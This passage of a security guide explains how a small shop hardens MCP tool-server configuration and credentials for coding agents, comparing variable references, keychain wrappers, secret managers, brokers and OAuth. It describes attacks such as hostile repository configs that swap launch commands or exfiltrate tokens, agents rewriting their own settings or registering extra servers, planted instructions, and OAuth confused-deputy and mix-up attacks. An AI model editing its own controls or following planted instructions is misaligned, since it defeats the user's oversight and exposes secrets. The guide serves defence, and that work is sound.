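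Ordinary file permissions don't achieve this on Dana's laptop. If Dana makes the user-level file read-only, the agent can make it writable again, because it runs under the same account. Making the administrator account the file's owner isn't enough either, because Dana's account still owns the folder and can replace the file with a new one. Enforcing the rule requires a sandbox that covers every process the agent starts, or a settings folder that only an administrator can change. Codex's second copy shows why the sandbox has to cover every process.

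Write protection is less practical for `.mcp.json` in the repository. Git rewrites the file when the user pulls a colleague's edit or switches branches, and agents often run those commands, which would fail if a sandbox blocked the write. Requiring approval after each change works better for this file.

### Central lists and code review

A company can decide which tool servers are permitted instead of leaving that decision to the project or the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that Claude Code supports centrally managed policies and rules for individual tool servers. An administrator can use such controls to list the permitted servers, and a project can then choose only from that list. If the list specifies complete commands and addresses, it blocks both the swapped command in MCPoison and the server that Codex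 registered.

Central lists of servers take up administrators' time, because someone has to examine each new server before developers can use it. They also have no effect on hooks or on a redirected service address, so the policy has to restrict those settings separately. In a shop with two developers, Dana would be writing the policy for Dana's own machine, but it would still help against a hostile repository.

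Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend reviewing changes to configuration as strictly as changes to code. GitHub can require a named person's approval for edits to particular files, so the shop could do this for `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder. A dangerous change may look minor:

```diff
 "issues": {
   "command": "node",
-  "args": ["node_modules/@example/issue-tracker-server/dist/index.js"],
+  "args": ["tools/start-issues.js"],
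```

The new line runs `tools/start-issues.js`, a script from the repository, instead of the pinned package. The script could be a sensible wrapper written by a colleague, or it could copy Dana's keys, so the reviewer has to read it and check any later edits to it.

Code review protects only the branches that require it. If a developer fetches an outsider's pull request and opens it in Claude Code, Claude Code reads the outsider's settings before anyone has approved them. Reading changes to settings files on GitHub's website first is safer, because nothing in them can run there.

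### Do people read the prompts?

Several of these remedies end with a question to the user, and many users answer without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference.

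Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't ask specifically about approving new tool servers.

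Users are sometimes careless with approvals because they get so many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, although the script can do anything. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a host shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

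Fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions, though. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The second group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but its rate of blocking the overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower.

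Most people in that group had chosen "ask" and then said yes. They set 140 rules, four each, so the group had 35 members and faced 245 overreaching actions. They let 148 of these through, or about 60%, including 133 that they approved at a prompt. The difference between the groups implies that roughly 40% also got through when people had to approve every action. People might be more careful when they face real losses than in a simulation, but a prompt isn't a reliable barrier on its own.

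A prompt about a changed server has some advantages over the prompts in these studies. It should appear only a few times a year, so users have less chance to get used to it, and the host can show exactly what changed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new text) were less likely to approve four riskier types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This may only be because careful people do both kinds of checking, but a prompt that shows the old and new launch commands side by side at least gives the user something concrete to check.

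A build server tests code automatically after each change, so nobody is there to answer prompts. Adversa AI notes that such machines often trust the project folder and approve tool calls automatically, so an attack that needs one click on a laptop may need none there. An agent running on a build server should ignore tool servers from pull requests and start only those on a fixed list.

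## How can secrets be kept out of the file?

Dana's issue-tracker entry now starts a pinned package, and the shop reviews every change to `.mcp.json`. But the file still contains the tracker token and the database password. Dana first replaces both, because old commits and backups contain the current values, and then needs a place outside the file to store the new ones.

Wherever Dana keeps a secret, some program has to fetch it when the server starts. The methods differ in where the secret is stored, which program fetches it and which programs hold it afterwards. The sections below describe them roughly from weakest to strongest.

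### Variable references

With a variable reference, the file contains only the name of an environment variable, and Claude Code fills in the value at start-up. Dana's first rewrite changes one line:

```json
"issues": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["node_modules/@example/issue-tracker-server/dist/index.js"],
  "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "${TRACKER_TOKEN}" }
}
```

The whole team can share this entry, with each developer supplying a personal token. `claude mcp list` shows the reference instead of the value, so Dana can paste its output into a request for help. According to Anthropic, if the variable is missing, Claude Code prints a warning and passes on the literal text `${TRACKER_TOKEN}`, which the tracker will reject.

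The other hosts have their own notation for environment variables. Cursor uses `${env:NAME}`, according to its manual page for tool servers, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. VS Code uses the same form in its own file format but `${NAME}` in a shared `.mcp.json`. Codex has separate fields for variable names. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, `env_vars` lists the variables that Codex forwards to a local server, and `bearer_token_env_var` names the variable that holds a remote server's token.

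The value still has to be set somewhere, and many developers set it in a shell profile such as `.bashrc`, a plain-text file that the shell runs when it starts. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in `.bashrc` files, world-readable configuration files and `.env` files. Some developers also share their shell profiles on GitHub, so a secret could again be committed by accident.

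Setting the variable in a shell profile may not work. In *Config interpolation ${env:NAME} not working in headers for remote MCP servers*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a Linux user reports that Cursor sent the literal reference to a server instead of the variable's value. The reply explains that an editor started from a desktop icon often doesn't receive variables from the shell profile, and it suggests `/etc/environment` as one permanent place to set them. On a typical Linux machine every account can read that file, so putting a token there could expose it to more people than before. The user worked around the problem by putting the key back into the configuration.

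References also don't protect launch arguments. If Dana replaced the database connection string with `${DATABASE_URL}`, the password would still appear in the process list, so Dana has to move it out of `args` altogether. Most PostgreSQL libraries read a variable called `PGPASSWORD` when the connection string contains no password, so Dana can shorten the string and add this line to the database entry:

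```json
"env": { "PGPASSWORD": "${SHOP_DB_PASSWORD}" }
```

The agent's own commands can also print any variable that Dana exports for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex setting, `shell_environment_policy`, that can limit this kind of exposure by withholding variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.

Anyone who edits a shared configuration can refer to any environment variable on a colleague's machine. A hostile entry could send a colleague's npm token to an attacker by using the attacker's web address and putting `${NPM_TOKEN}` in the headers. Claude Code guards against this by treating a set of well-known credential variables, including `NPM_TOKEN` and Anthropic's own keys, as empty in the `url` and `headers` of remote servers. It still fills in variables with general names such as `API_KEY`, so Dana has to check which variables a new entry uses before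 approving it.

### A prompt from the host

VS Code can prompt the user for the secret. The configuration declares an input with an identifier, such as `tracker-token`, and the server's entry refers to it as `${input:tracker-token}`. When the server first starts, VS Code opens a box for the value, which it hides during typing if the input sets `password` to true. According to VS Code (2025), the prompt appears only once, and the editor then encrypts the value. Later starts use the stored copy.

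Unlike a variable reference, this method never requires Dana to create a plain-text file. The value also stays out of the editor's general environment, so a command that prints the agent's variables doesn't reveal it. The server still receives it as an ordinary environment variable or header. Malware running under Dana's account can read it there or attack the editor's secret store.

The larger problem is that few other programs support these prompts. In *Secure secret handing for MCPs*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the user Piotr_Olchawa asked how to use them after a security team had banned secrets in `mcp.json`. The reply was that Cursor silently ignores the `inputs` list and doesn't fill in the references. Claude Code has a masked prompt for an OAuth application's client secret, but its manual describes no equivalent for an ordinary API key.

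Even inside VS Code, the prompts don't work in sessions that use GitHub Copilot's own agent runtime, since VS Code doesn't forward servers with prompted values to those sessions. Entering the secret in an ordinary session first doesn't help, because VS Code rejects these servers before it looks up the value. A team that uses both kinds of session therefore needs a second method or a server that supports OAuth.

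### The operating system's keychain

A keychain is an encrypted store that the operating system unlocks when the user logs in. macOS has Keychain, Windows has Credential Manager, and most Linux desktops have a keyring service. Hosts already use keychains for some of their own secrets. Claude Code puts OAuth client secrets in the macOS Keychain, and Codex can keep its login in a keychain, although OpenAI's sample configuration lists a file as the default.

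None of the four hosts documents a field that copies an arbitrary key from the keychain into a local server's environment. Dana can do it with a wrapper, a short script that fetches the token and then starts the server. On Dana's Linux laptop, the script `with-tracker-token` looks like this:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
TRACKER_TOKEN="$(secret-tool lookup service issue-tracker)" || exit 1
export TRACKER_TOKEN
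exec "$@"
```

The second line asks the keyring for the token and stops if there is none. The last line runs whatever command the configuration supplies. Dana's second rewrite of the entry is:

```json
"issues": {
  "command": "with-tracker-token",
  "args": ["node", "node_modules/@example/issue-tracker-server/dist/index.js"],
  "env": { "DBUS_SESSION_BUS_ADDRESS": "${DBUS_SESSION_BUS_ADDRESS}" }
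}
```

The `env` line contains no secret. It gives `secret-tool` the address it needs to reach the keyring, because this address may not be among the few variables that hosts pass on by default. Colleagues on other operating systems can install a script with the same name that uses their own keychain. Dana keeps the script outside the repository so that a colleague's commit can't change it.

The token is no longer in a plain-text file, and only the server's process receives it. A stolen backup contains the keyring in encrypted form. But the keyring is normally unlocked while Dana is logged in, and on a typical Linux desktop any program in Dana's session can then read any item in it. Malware and the agent can therefore both get the token by running the same `secret-tool` command as the wrapper.

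macOS is stricter in principle, because each Keychain item has a list of programs that may read it without asking. But if Dana saved the token with Apple's command-line tool `security`, that tool would be on the list, and any program can run it. An application that stores its own items gets better protection, as long as it doesn't use the shared tool to read them.

Keychains are also awkward to use on machines without a desktop. On a build server, nobody is there to unlock the keychain, and in a remote terminal session it may be locked.

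### Secret managers

A secret manager is a service that stores a team's secrets centrally and provides them to programs that have permission. Its command-line tool fetches the secrets at start-up and passes them to another program as environment variables, much as Dana's wrapper does. The shop can replace a key in one place, revoke a departing colleague's access and check a log to see who fetched which secret.

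Where Dana puts the tool determines how much of the session receives the secrets. Doppler's *GitHub Copilot*, a setup guide from a company that sells a secret manager, recommends starting the whole editor through the command `doppler run`. The agent's commands and tool calls then inherit the secrets. That suits a developer who wants the agent to use them directly, but it lets the agent print them. If Dana instead puts `doppler run` in the issue tracker's launch command, only that server and its helper programs receive the secrets.

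The manager requires authentication, so Dana's laptop must hold a login or access token for it. Malware that steals this credential can fetch every secret it gives access to. Doppler's guide uses a read-only token with limited access, which reduces the damage. It also warns that `mcp.json` doesn't expand shell variables such as `$DOPPLER_COPILOT_TOKEN`. A user who gets an error from that notation might paste the real token into the file, which would then again contain a plain-text secret, one that gives access to several others.

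*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends secret managers and short-lived tokens to protect against the theft of keys from environment variables. A manager that delivers a fixed key in a variable removes the copy on disk, but the key can still be stolen from the server's environment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that many agent frameworks still tell developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

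### Header helpers

Claude Code can also run a command that produces the credential for a remote server. The server's entry names the command in its `headersHelper` field, and Claude Code runs it each time it connects. The command must print a JSON object of headers, such as `{"Authorization": "Bearer ..."}`, within ten seconds, and Claude Code adds those headers to its requests. If a tool call fails with an authorization error, Claude Code runs the command again, reconnects and retries the call once.

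A helper is most useful when the service can issue short-lived tokens. The helper might use the company's single sign-on to request a token that expires in fifteen minutes, so a copy left in a log soon stops working. If the tracker issues only permanent keys, the helper can only read one from the keychain. In both cases, any program running as Dana can call the helper and receive a working credential.

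Because `headersHelper` is a shell command, it also lets a remote entry start a program on the user's machine, which a hostile repository could exploit to run its own code. Claude Code therefore runs the command only after the user has accepted the trust dialog for that particular folder. Before version 2.1.238, non-interactive sessions ran these commands without checking for trust, and interactive sessions ran them if the user had trusted a parent folder.

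When the helper comes from a project's `.mcp.json`, Claude Code also removes variables with credential-like names from the helper's environment. A helper in Dana's shared file couldn't read `TRACKER_TOKEN` from the environment, so it would have to get the token from a file or the keychain. The restriction doesn't apply to entries that Dana keeps at user or local scope.

The other hosts offer less. VS Code has an input type that runs an editor command and uses the result, so an extension could supply a token this way. OpenAI documents a command that fetches tokens for model providers in Codex, but its list of fields for tool servers has no such option, and neither does Cursor's. The table summarizes what the four manuals document for tool servers:

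| Method | Claude Code | VS Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable reference | `${NAME}` | `${env:NAME}`, or `${NAME}` in `.mcp.json` | `${env:NAME}` | `env_vars`, `bearer_token_env_var`, `env_http_headers` |
| Separate environment file | Not documented | `envFile` | `envFile`, local servers only | Not documented |
| Prompt with storage | OAuth client secret only | `${input:...}` | Not supported | Not documented |
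| Command that supplies the value | `headersHelper`, remote servers only | `command` input | Not documented | Not documented |

### Credential brokers

With every method so far, the tool server ends up with a usable credential. A broker avoids this by keeping the key and making the authenticated request itself. The server sends its request without the real key, the broker checks the destination and adds the key, and the outside service sees a normal call:

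```
tool server  -- request with a dummy token -->       broker
broker       -- same request with the real token --> issue tracker
broker       <-- reply --                            issue tracker
tool server  <-- reply --                            broker
```

Requests to web services are usually encrypted, so a broker can't add a key to them in transit without decrypting them. One solution is for the program to send its request to the broker's address. In the healthcare design in *Caging the Agents*, for example, the agent calls a port on its own machine, and a separate container behind that port adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic's service. Alternatively, the broker can decrypt the traffic using a certificate that the program has to trust.

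Setting up a proxy can be quick. Infisical, which sells a secret manager, lets users define rules such as "requests to this address get this key." One command starts the proxy, and a second starts Claude Code and routes its traffic through the proxy. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists similar designs at Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain. Many of these serve agents in hosted sandboxes, where the operator already controls the network.

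A broker is less convenient on Dana's laptop because the tracker key belongs to a local tool server, whose requests must also go through the broker. The server has to respect proxy settings or let Dana change the tracker's address, and the host has to pass those settings on. If the server won't start without a token, Dana also needs to supply a dummy one. An HTTP broker can't handle the database login, because PostgreSQL uses a different protocol.

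Some products that inject credentials act as brokers for only some of them. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, has a router that removes any key the agent supplies and adds the real model key outside the sandbox. For other services, according to NVIDIA, OpenShell places the credentials inside the sandbox, where the agent's code can read them. A buyer therefore has to ask which keys the product withholds from the agent.

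Opinions also differ on whether an agent should hold a temporary credential. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) proposes a broker that issues short-lived, narrow substitutes for the real keys. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the status of a standard, and its first version expired in September 2026. agentgateway (2026), a maker of gateway software, prefers to give the agent nothing reusable, arguing that "shrinking the window isn't the same as closing it." With a temporary credential, the broker needn't handle every request. A broker that does handle every request can log and filter them, but an outage stops all the agent's work, and an attacker who takes over the broker gets every key.

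### Using a key without seeing it

A broker keeps the key secret, but anyone who can reach the broker can still use the key. If an attacker plants an instruction to delete Dana's bug reports and the agent follows it, the broker will add the real token to the request unless a rule forbids it. Other people on the same machine may also be able to use the key, because a local port is normally open to every account. The broker has to identify its callers to keep these people out.

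Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) address both problems in *CapSeal* with a broker that runs on the user's machine. They argue that a general-purpose proxy leaves the agent too much freedom to redirect requests or change their contents. The agent first asks the broker for permission to perform one kind of action, such as sending a POST request to a particular path at a particular address. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session.

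Each request that uses the handle must include a new sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so an attacker can't replay an old request. The broker checks the request's address, path, size and headers, then the structure of its body, before adding the key. It also removes credentials from the reply, because some services repeat the request headers in their error messages. For remote logins over SSH, the broker runs an approved command itself and compares the remote machine's identity with a stored fingerprint.

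These rules take more work to write than a list of addresses and keys, because somebody has to describe every permitted request. CapSeal also assumes that the operating system keeps processes apart and that the attacker has no administrator rights. It identifies callers through the local socket they use, which works well against other accounts, but malware running under Dana's own account is harder to exclude. If the broker runs under that account too, the malware may be able to read the broker's memory or stored keys.

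The table compares the methods for the tracker token. "Reads" means the attacker can copy the credential, and "uses" means the attacker can make requests with it but can't copy it.

| Method | Accidental commit | Another user | Malware under Dana's account | Hostile tool server | The model's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in `.mcp.json` | Exposed | Reads, if permissions allow | Reads | Reads | Exposed if the agent opens the file |
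| Variable reference | Safe, unless Dana publishes the shell profile | Depends on where Dana sets the variable | Reads | Reads | Exposed if the agent prints its variables |
| Prompt stored by VS Code | Safe | Safe | Reads | Reads | Exposed if the agent inspects the server's process |
| Keychain with a wrapper | Safe | Safe | Reads while unlocked | Reads | Exposed if the agent runs the lookup |
| Secret manager around the server | Safe | Safe, if the manager's login is private | Reads | Reads | Exposed if the agent runs the manager's tool |
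| Header helper with short-lived tokens | Safe | Safe, if the helper's own login is private | Reads a new token at any time | Reads a token that soon expires | Exposed if the agent runs the helper |
| Broker under Dana's account | Safe | Uses, if the port is open | Uses, and probably reads | Uses | Safe, unless the agent reads the broker's storage |
| Broker under a separate account | Safe | Uses, if the port is open | Uses | Uses | Safe |

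The hostile-server column covers only what the server normally receives. A hostile local server without a sandbox can also do everything in the malware column, so a broker running under Dana's account gives much less protection than one running under a separate account or on another machine.

### Binding a key to hardware

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) objects that vaults and proxies still depend on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the broker's key leaks, a thief can use it from any computer. Ganesan's alternative borrows from passkeys, a login method in which a device proves its identity with a private key that never leaves its security chip.

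In this design, a separate program with its own privileges creates one key pair per agent and service inside the chip. The user signs a statement of what the agent may do and for how long. When the agent needs access, the software running it supplies the service's address from the live connection, so a misled model can't choose a different one. The chip signs the service's challenge, and the service issues a short-lived token that works only with that key. For risky actions, the user must also approve the specific request, perhaps on a phone.

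Malware running under Dana's account couldn't copy such a key, but it could request a signature from the program. The program would then have to detect that the request came from a process it hadn't started. Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker on some operating systems. The services would also have to accept the new signatures or a compatible standard. For those that don't, the design falls back on a broker with an ordinary token.

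### What has been measured

Ganesan hasn't fully implemented the design, and the security analysis is informal. It compares the design with five past incidents, which helps find gaps but can't reveal programming errors or show how often users would approve a harmful request.

CapSeal is further along: Jin and colleagues built a prototype in Rust and connected it to MCP. They compare its speed with direct access and with two other tools that mediate access, on the same web and SSH tasks. This comparison measures the delay that a broker adds, but not how well it stops attacks. The paper includes a plan for testing that with planted instructions, misused tools and SSH abuse. Its stated security goals depend on the assumptions about the operating system.

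A convincing test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a broker, attack both groups, and count stolen keys separately from harmful requests made by the agents. A broker could eliminate key theft without reducing harmful requests, since agents could still make them through the broker.

For one developer with three tool servers, the keychain wrapper probably offers the best protection for the effort. The four-line script keeps the token out of the repository and the backups, and it works with any host that can start a program. Dana uses one copy for the tracker token and another for the database password. A broker is worth the extra work when agents run unattended or read a lot of text from strangers, especially on a server where the broker can have its own account.

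## What do OAuth and short-lived tokens change?

The keychain wrapper keeps Dana's tracker token out of the configuration file, but the token never expires, and the local server still receives it. Suppose the tracker company also runs a remote server that supports OAuth. Dana can then revoke the old token, remove the wrapper and the pinned package, and shorten the entry to an address:

```json
"issues": {
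  "type": "http",
  "url": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp"
}
```

The entry contains no secret and starts no program, so Dana can safely commit it. Each colleague who uses it signs in with a personal account. Dana can no longer pin a version, because the tracker company may change the server's code at any time. But that code now runs on the company's machines and can't open files on Dana's laptop.

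### How the host gets a token

The host needs only the address to find out where Dana can sign in. The sign-in happens at an authorization server, a service that identifies users and issues tokens. The tracker company may run it or leave the job to a login provider. The Model Context Protocol specification sets out this order:

```
1  host    -> MCP server            request without a token
2  host    <- MCP server            status 401 and the address of a metadata file
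3  host    -> MCP server            fetch that file, which names the authorization server
4  host    -> authorization server  fetch its sign-in and token addresses
5  browser -> authorization server  Dana signs in and approves the access
6  browser -> host                  a one-time code and the name of the issuer
7  host    -> authorization server  the code, a secret verifier, the MCP server's address
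8  host    <- authorization server  an access token, often with a refresh token
9  host    -> MCP server            the original request, now with the access token
```

Dana sees only the browser page in step 5, and Claude Code never receives Dana's password. A desktop host usually collects the code in step 6 by listening on a local address such as `http://localhost:3000/callback`. Another program might intercept the code on the way, so the host protects it with a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange):

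```
verifier  = a long random string, new for each sign-in
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))
```

The host sends the challenge in step 5 and reveals the verifier only in step 7. The authorization server then hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge, so someone who has only the code can't use it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a host must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

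The same document recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify how long they should last. Suppose Dana's token lasts an hour. After that, the MCP server responds with status 401 again. The host sends its refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without opening the browser. If the authorization server didn't issue a refresh token, Dana has to sign in again.

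Desktop programs can't keep a secret of their own from the person who runs them, so the authorization server must also replace their refresh tokens after each use. If a thief and the program both try the same token, the later attempt fails, and the server can treat it as a sign of theft.

### One token for one server

An access token is normally a bearer token, so a dishonest MCP server could take the one that Dana's host sends and try it elsewhere. MCP therefore ties each token to one server, which OAuth calls the token's audience. The host names the MCP server's address in steps 5 and 7, in a parameter called `resource`, and the authorization server writes it into the token. Decoded, Dana's token might look like this:

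```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, `sub` the user, `aud` the audience and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since 1970. `scope` lists the permitted actions. Every MCP server must check the audience and reject tokens meant for another server. The host must send the `resource` parameter, but the check works only if the authorization server supports that parameter, and some don't.

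The tracker's MCP server probably calls the tracker's ordinary web service to do its work. The specification forbids the server from forwarding Dana's token to that service, a practice known as token passthrough, although this would be the easiest way to build it. Forwarding works only if one of the two skips the audience check, so that either the web service accepts tokens meant for the MCP server or the MCP server accepts tokens meant for the web service.

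The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists the consequences. A thief with a stolen token for the web service could use the MCP server to reach the data. Rate limits that depend on the token's audience would stop working, and the web service's logs might show requests as coming from the wrong program, which makes an incident hard to investigate. The MCP server has to obtain a separate token from the web service's authorization server instead.

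### The confused-deputy attack on a proxy

A server that correctly obtains its own tokens can still give an attacker access if it becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for an outsider's benefit. The MCP guidance describes a version of this problem that affects proxies, which are MCP servers placed in front of another company's service.

Suppose Dana uses a proxy for an online document service. The document service recognizes the proxy by one fixed client ID, `mcp-proxy`, no matter which host application the proxy is working for. The attack then goes as follows:

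1. Dana connects Claude Code to the proxy. The document service asks whether `mcp-proxy` may read Dana's documents, and Dana agrees.
2. The document service stores a cookie in Dana's browser that records this consent.
3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, which accepts registrations from anyone, and gives an address on the attacker's own website as the callback.
4. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts a sign-in for the new client.
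5. Dana clicks. The browser arrives at the document service with a request from `mcp-proxy`, and because the cookie is there, the service skips its consent screen.
6. The document service sends a code to the proxy. The proxy creates a code of its own and sends it to the callback that the attacker registered.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy and reads Dana's documents through it.

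PKCE doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker started the sign-in and so has the verifier. The audience check doesn't stop it either, because the attacker uses the token at the proxy, where it is valid. Even a strict comparison of callback addresses finds a match, because the attacker registered the address beforehand.

The attack requires a fixed client ID, open registration, a consent cookie and a proxy that doesn't show its own consent page. The last is the easiest for the proxy's operator to change. Before the proxy sends anyone to the document service, it must show that page and record the approval for that one client. The page has to name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the code. Attackers can register under any name, including "Claude Code", so the address is a better clue for Dana than the name.

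### What the July 2026 revision changed

The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 tightened the authorization rules in six places. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that the changes apply established OAuth practice, rather than new concepts, to hosts that deal with many MCP servers and therefore with many authorization servers.

The new rule on stored credentials applies to those that identify the host application, not to Dana's tokens. An authorization server identifies each host by a client ID, sometimes with a secret, and the host saves both for later sign-ins. The tracker's metadata file might later name a different authorization server, because the company has changed its login provider or because an attacker has edited the file. A host that didn't check for this change would send its saved secret to the new server.

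Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the host must store these credentials under the issuer's name and must not use them with any other authorization server. If the authorization server changes, the host must register again with the new one. If a person arranged the credentials in advance, the host should show an error rather than silently try them with the new server.

Another change requires hosts to check who issued the code in step 6. The check counters a mix-up attack, which becomes likelier when one host talks to many servers. Suppose Dana adds a malicious MCP server that has its own authorization server. When the host opens the sign-in page, the attacker's server forwards the browser to the tracker's real login page, and Dana approves there. The host receives a genuine tracker code but sends it, together with the verifier, to the attacker. To prevent this, the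 host records the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compares it with the `iss` value that comes back:

| The metadata promises an `iss` value | The response contains one | The host |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues |

In the mix-up attack, the host reads metadata written by the attacker, who can put anything in it. The protection therefore depends on the honest authorization server including its name in its response. The current revision only recommends this, so the attack can still succeed against a tracker that leaves the name out. The maintainers expect to require it in a future revision.

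The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, the procedure that let the attacker sign up with the proxy. A program sends a name and a callback address to the authorization server and gets a client ID back. Developers no longer had to register every host with every server by hand, but anyone could use the procedure.

In the replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, the host's maker publishes a small file at a web address, and that address serves as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file and accepts only the callback addresses listed there. An attacker can also publish such a file, but can't put it at an address on Anthropic's website.

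Another program on the user's machine can still impersonate a desktop host, because the host's callback is an address on that machine. The program can, for example, present Claude Code's public client ID and listen on that address. The authorization server must therefore show the callback's host name during sign-in, and should warn the user when the file lists only local addresses.

Dynamic registration will also remain in the Model Context Protocol until at least July 2027, because the new deprecation policy requires the maintainers to wait at least twelve months before removing a feature. Until then, hosts may fall back on it when an authorization server offers nothing better.

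### Sign-in managed by the employer

OAuth as described so far leaves every decision to the individual user. In a company with thirty tool servers, each new employee faces thirty consent pages, and when an employee leaves, an administrator has to revoke access service by service. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

An optional MCP extension called enterprise-managed authorization moves these decisions to the company's identity provider, the system that already handles employees' logins. According to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells login software, it became stable in June 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* gives the sequence:

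```
employee signs in once        -> host receives an ID token
host presents the ID token    -> identity provider checks company policy
policy allows the server      -> host receives an ID-JAG for that server
host presents the ID-JAG      -> server's authorization server issues an access token
```

An ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant) is a signed statement from the identity provider about who the employee is, addressed to one authorization server. The employee sees no consent page for the individual server. Access depends on the employee's groups and roles, so it can change automatically when they move to another department, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out.

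When an administrator revokes an employee's access centrally, the identity provider stops issuing ID-JAGs, so the employee can no longer get new tokens. Existing tokens may keep working, although the MCP documentation states that revocation takes immediate effect. Atlassian, one of the first companies to adopt the extension, notes that the service's own authorization server stays in control of access tokens. A token issued at 9:00 for one hour may therefore work until 10:00, even if the administrator blocks the employee at 9:05, unless that server cancels it.

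The extension helps only if the identity provider, the host and the server's authorization server all support it. The Model Context Protocol announcement named Okta as the first identity provider and Claude, Claude Code and VS Code among the hosts. Seven services supported it then, including Figma and Linear. WorkOS later added Datadog, Notion and Slack. Dana's two-person shop has no identity provider and would gain little from one.

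### How many servers use OAuth?

The most quoted adoption figures come from the security company Astrix. Its *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published on October 15, reports that about 88% of servers need some credential, but that OAuth accounts for only 8.5% of servers and fixed secrets, meaning API keys and personal access tokens, for 53%. It also reports that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables.

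Skverer's team collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file. The model couldn't identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers, three times the share that use OAuth. If all of those used OAuth, the OAuth share would be about 35%, though that is very unlikely. The 5,200 servers in the paper's title are actually repositories, and about 30% of them did not contain a genuine MCP server. Because the study covers published code, mostly for servers that people run themselves, it can't show how large companies' remote servers handle sign-in.

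For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted running servers instead. They found 28,715 candidate addresses through two search engines for connected devices, sent each an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. They checked 100 by hand and found one mistake.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
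|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that its owner had put online without a login. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

Other surveys report very different figures because they selected servers differently. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers tested in July 2026, or 91.8%, had no OAuth. But Padilla excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error, which removed many of those with OAuth. Servers without OAuth may also still restrict access. In the one scan where Padilla counted open servers, 106 of 464 let anybody call tools without a credential.

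*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found the opposite in a small sample from two public directories, where 63 of 76 reachable servers demanded authentication. Of the 76, 56 ran on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts its own OAuth login in front of every server, and none of those was open. Among the 20 hosted elsewhere, seven were open. Developers who choose Smithery may be more careful than others, but the platform's default login is the simpler explanation. That login also protects users of servers whose authors never thought about security.

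### OAuth with missing checks

A server can support OAuth and still skip the checks that make it safe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers with their own accounts and confirmed 325 flaws, at least one in every server. Nine of the flaws have received CVE numbers. The confirmed flaws included:

| What the authorization server does wrong | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any callback address | 114 |
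| Accepts a sign-in without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the code will go | 72 |
| Sends the code to an address that the client never registered | 28 |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Accepts the same code twice | 6 |

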